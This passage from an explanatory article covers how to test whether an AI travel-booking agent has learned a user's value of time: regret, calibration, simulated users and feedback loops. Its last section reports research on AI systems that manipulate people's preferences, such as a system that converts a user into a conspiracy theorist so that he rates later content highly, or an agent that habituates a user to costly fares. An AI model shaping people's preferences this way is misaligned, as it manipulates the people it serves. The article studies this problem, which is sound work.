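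Most people will rarely open such a profile, so with each booking the agent should also briefly explain what it rejected. For example, it might write, "I bought B for $260, and it takes three hours. A was $180 but takes six. At $30 an hour for your time, B was $10 better for you." Ana can check this in a few seconds, and it shows her the one number she might want to change, the $30 hourly rate. It also makes her later behaviour more informative, since silence after seeing the alternative is at least some evidence that the agent chose well.

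An agent that stopped on the first of 88 pages can't list a better flight on page 12, so its account should state how many flights it compared. The software should also take the prices and times from the search records rather than have the model recall them. Li and colleagues found that agents sometimes came across the best product but rejected it because they had misread or forgotten a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price. A model that made this mistake would repeat it in its account.

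Such records could also help if Ana disputed a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps signed records of what a user asked for and approved, which could prove that she had asked for the cheapest flight. But as Wagman points out, a signature can't prove that the agent interpreted her preferences correctly. Wagman describes an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget, but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. No rule yet determines who should bear the loss.

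## Testing whether the agent has learned the trade-off

When an agent has learned the wrong value for a user's time, the mistake is hard to find because each booking looks reasonable by itself.

### Accuracy, calibration and regret

The simplest measure is accuracy on held-out choices. A tester sets aside some of the choices Ana made herself, lets the agent learn from the rest, and counts how many of the held-out choices it predicts correctly.

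Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose Ana takes ten trips, one for a client meeting and nine for holidays. The fares are as usual, except that on two holidays the faster flight costs only $50 more than the slower one, which makes it just $5 worse for her. One agent always buys the slower flight. Another buys the faster flight for the meeting and those two holidays.

| Agent | Right flight | Total regret | Mean regret per trip |
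|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys the slower flight | 90% | $100 | $10 |
| Buys the faster flight three times | 80% | $10 | $1 |

The less accurate agent costs her a tenth as much. An agent can also raise its accuracy by ignoring rare occasions. Viola (2026) recalls in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* that John Finley's experimental tornado forecasts of 1884 were 96.6% correct, but that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

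Even an agent that knew all three of Ana's values exactly wouldn't predict every choice she makes, because she isn't perfectly consistent. Under the logit model, she buys the better flight 99% of the time before a client meeting, 85% of the time for a holiday and 62% of the time for an ordinary trip. Over one trip of each kind, the agent would predict about 82% of her choices on average. The 18% it got wrong wouldn't leave her worse off, because it would still buy the better flight.

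Calibration measures whether the agent's probabilities are right. If it gives flight B a 70% chance on many trips, Ana should choose B on about 70% of them. This matters because the agent uses its probabilities to decide when to ask her something. Arcanjo and colleagues' language-model prior was more accurate than the uninformed prior for Chinese car buyers, but it was too confident when it was wrong. Its log-loss was 1.150, worse than the 1.099 it would have scored by giving each of the three cars a one-third chance.

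Good calibration isn't enough either. If Ana buys B on half her trips, an agent that always gives B a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which trips those will be. An agent may also fail to act on its own probabilities. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for wrong answers rose, models fell further short of what they would have scored by following their stated confidence. A tester therefore has to check what the agent buys as well as what it predicts.

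Regret directly measures how much the user loses when the agent recommends a worse option. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) define it for outings as the utility of the best available activity minus the utility of the recommended one, with travel time priced at the traveller's own value of time. They distinguish regret from whether the outing was worth making at all. Satisfaction ratings tend to mix the two. Ana may give her trip to Chicago five stars because she enjoyed the city, even if the agent bought the wrong flight.

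Total regret in dollars is hard to compare between users who take different trips. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) divides average regret by the average gap between the best and worst options. The gaps on Ana's ten trips add up to $355, so the first agent's regret was 28% of the total gap and the second's was about 3%.

Regret also shows how accurate the estimate needs to be. The agent buys the wrong flight only when the break-even value lies between its estimate and Ana's true value, so her loss can't exceed the error in the estimate multiplied by the hours the faster flight saves. If the estimate is off by $10 an hour and the faster flight saves three hours, she loses at most $30.

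Nobody can observe the true value Ana puts on an hour, or how she would have felt about the flight she didn't take, so the tester has to estimate her value from choices the agent hasn't seen. If those choices show only that an hour is worth between $26.67 and $40 to her, an agent that bought A at the original prices cost her between nothing and $40.

### A test in five steps

The tester should start by holding out whole kinds of occasion. Suppose the agent learns from Ana's ordinary trips and holidays but sees none of her client meetings. Its average for those two kinds is $22.50 an hour. If it uses that figure for a meeting, it buys A and loses her $100. Holding out trips at random would probably hide this failure, because the agent would still learn from other meetings. The agent can pass by working out from her calendar that the trip is urgent, or by asking her.

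Next, the tester offers the agent pairs of flights in which the faster one costs more, with the extra cost sometimes below the estimated break-even price and sometimes above it. If the agent values an hour of an ordinary trip at $29, a flight that saves three hours breaks even at $87 extra. The agent should buy it at $45 extra and refuse it at $135. An agent that has learned only that Ana likes fast flights will buy it at both prices. The tester can then raise the extra cost in small steps until the agent switches to the slower flight, and divide that amount by three to get the hourly value the agent acts on. An agent that reports $29 an hour but keeps buying the faster flight up to $150 extra is acting as if an hour were worth $50.

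Ana's own answers are less reliable near her break-even price of $90. She would pick the better flight about 90% of the time when the price difference is $45 or $135, but only 68% of the time when it is $75 or $105. Pairs with a difference near $90 therefore need more repetitions.

Swapping the order of the options exposes an agent that favours a position in the list. If the faster flight always came first, an agent that always picked the first flight would seem to prefer speed. Kireyev excluded models that picked the first-listed hotel more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. That cut-off is sensible for measuring a model's preferences over both orders, but Ana sees the result of only one order. A tester should count every pair for which swapping the flights changes the agent's choice, even if the agent would pass Kireyev's cut-off.

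The fourth step is to change one irrelevant fact in the profile, such as Ana's favourite novelist, and see whether the booking changes. This exposes stereotyping and misapplied memories. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, describing a traveller as male instead of female raised GPT-4o's value of time by 3% to 7%, even when wage, age, education and trip purpose were the same. A 5% rise would move the agent's break-even price only from $87 to about $91, so the tester needs pairs of options close to that price to detect it. Repeating the test with the profile unchanged shows how much the agent's answers vary by chance. It also helps to change a relevant fact, such as who pays, because an agent that ignored the profile would pass the first version of the test.

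In the last step, Ana and the agent each choose a flight before seeing the other's pick. If she saw the agent's pick first, she might go along with it, and the tester would mistake her agreement for a correct prediction. When the picks differ, the tester can show her both and ask why. She may say she misread an arrival time, in which case the agent may have chosen better. Some of the choices should be for real trips that she will pay for, because people can answer hypothetical questions carelessly.

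Ana takes too few trips for her ordinary bookings to replace this test. If an agent gets eight trips out of ten right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. An agent that makes a $100 mistake on one trip in twenty has a 60% chance of making no such mistake in ten trips.

### How well simulated users match real people

Developers can run thousands of tests with simulated users, whose true preferences they know. But if a simulated Ana chooses by the logit formula and values her time at $30 an hour, and the agent uses the same formula to recover the $30, the test shows mainly that the software works. A better test includes simulated users who break the agent's assumptions, such as one who refuses every flight before 7 a.m., one who has to follow a travel policy, and one who buys whatever is at the top of the list.

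Many developers use language models to play the user instead. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 of these simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks involving airlines and shops. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, on up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than people and tended to give more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. A prompt designed to make one simulator more realistic lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

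People also counted as successes 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic scoring marked as failures. Some of the automatic scores were probably too strict, but some participants may have missed the agent's mistakes, just as Ana may see nothing wrong with a $180 ticket.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulator affects the results too. With the same agent, changing the model that played the user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised success on shopping tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The researchers then had people play the user on 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded in 39.0% of the American participants' attempts. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8% of their attempts. Part of that second gap is probably chance, because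 the researchers classified each task from only five simulated runs, and an agent can fail five times through bad luck.

The simulations were also less accurate for some groups. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 percentage points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A developer who tested only with simulated users would miss both differences.

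Participants in both studies were told what to ask for, so the results concern how people talk to an agent rather than what they would pay to save an hour. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including some about economic preferences and prices, then had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. Its accuracy, measured by how close its predictions were to the real answers on each scale, was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% when it had only demographic facts and 73.4% when it had no personal information. The correlation between real and predicted answers averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone, so the extra answers helped only a little.

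Simulated travellers may also differ too little in how they value time from one kind of trip to another. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued time 10% to 14% less on leisure trips than on business trips. If a simulated Ana valued an hour at $60 before a client meeting, she would value an hour at about $52 to $54 on holiday and choose flight B for both trips. If the real Ana valued her holiday time much less, a test with the simulated Ana would not reveal that the agent was wrong to buy her fast flights for holidays.

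Simulators can still help to compare versions of an agent, but a high correlation with real results is weaker evidence than it seems. Viola calculated the most that someone could lose by relying on an evaluator with a given correlation to pick the best option for each task. With fifteen or more options, a correlation of 0.9 gives no guarantee about the size of that loss. Even the highest of 51 correlations published in robotics papers, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 percentage points in success rate. These are worst cases, so actual losses may be smaller.

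An evaluator can rank the options correctly on every task and still choose the worse agent. Suppose it uses a simulator that correctly ranks B higher for a client meeting and A higher for a holiday, but estimates the loss from buying A for the meeting at $10 instead of $100. Over one trip of each kind, the simulator shows a $10 loss for an agent that always buys A and a $35 loss for one that always buys B. The developer releases the first agent, which actually loses $100.

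Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain to check whether the ranking holds. For a travel agent, the smaller set should include every important kind of occasion.

### When the agent learns from its own bookings

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as a closed loop in which the agent acts on its picture of the user, then refines that picture using the results and her feedback. But if the agent records its own bookings as her choices, the loop can run without any information from her.

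Suppose two agents book Ana's ordinary trips at the original prices, and each counts its own bookings as Ana's choices. One starts with the even prior, which averages $35 an hour, so it buys B. The other starts with the lower prior, which averages $24, so it buys A. After five bookings, the first agent's estimate has risen to $57 and the second's has fallen to $15, and each agent assigns over 90% probability to a wrong value.

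The first agent's bookings have all been right, because option B leaves the user $10 better off on ordinary trips. Then the agent buys a flight that saves three hours for an extra $150, which leaves her $60 worse off. The usual accuracy test wouldn't have detected this problem, because the agent can predict every held-out "choice" if those choices are its own bookings.

Leaving out the bookings Ana complained about doesn't solve this, because people often accept a default. Uğurel and Yabe note that people settle for good enough when they have a lot to think about, and keep to habits even when better options exist. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent bought the wrong flight, and Ana sees only a confirmation. If she would complain about 5% of wrong flights and 1% of right ones, her silence lowers the chance of a mistake only from 50% to 49%. If she saw both flights and would complain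 about 50% of wrong ones and 5% of right ones, her silence would lower the chance to 34%.

The agent should therefore learn mainly from the choices recorded as Ana's own. To keep getting such choices, it can sometimes show her the flights without a recommendation and let her pick, perhaps on one trip in five. It should select those trips at random, because if it offered a choice only when it was unsure, it would never discover the mistakes it was confident about.

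The agent can use the same choice for testing and learning, as long as it records its prediction before the user picks and updates its estimate afterwards. It is best to start early. If the first agent offered Ana the $150 upgrade after its five bookings and she refused, its estimate would fall only from $57 to about $50, because it would still be based mostly on five choices she never made.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

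An agent may also change Ana's actual preferences. After a year of fast flights, she may find six-hour journeys harder to bear, and saving an hour on an ordinary trip may be worth $40 to her instead of $30. Suppose the agent then pays $105 extra to save her three hours. She is $15 worse off by her old value and $15 better off by her new one. A tester has to decide which value to use before calculating the regret.

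*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem with a model in which an AI system's actions can change the person's reward function. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one +100, so the total over three steps is +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected beforehand.

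Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count, and find problems with all of them:

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person started with | The system can lock in preferences the person would have outgrown |
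| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that path |
| Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at the present moment, with no planning ahead | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay off |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
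| All of them, so that none would favour the system doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples and assume that the system already knows the person's preferences and how these change. In practice it would have to learn both, which makes the problem harder. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having settled the question. A later paper by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues proposes holding an assistant to the standards of its role instead of having it maximise any one set of preferences.

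For flights, a change like Ana's may be harmless, since she may have discovered that she likes arriving early. The change is more worrying if the company behind the agent earns a commission on fares, because the company profits when she gets used to expensive flights.

The blind choices in the five-step test measure what Ana wants now, so they wouldn't reveal the change. A tester could have her choose between the same pairs of flights before she starts using the agent and again a year later, but if her answers had changed, the cause might be a new job or a baby. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, which nobody can observe for one person. A company with a waiting list could give the agent to a random half of the people on it, then compare the two groups' choices after a year. That would show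 how much the agent changes its users' value of time on average, but not how much it has changed Ana's.
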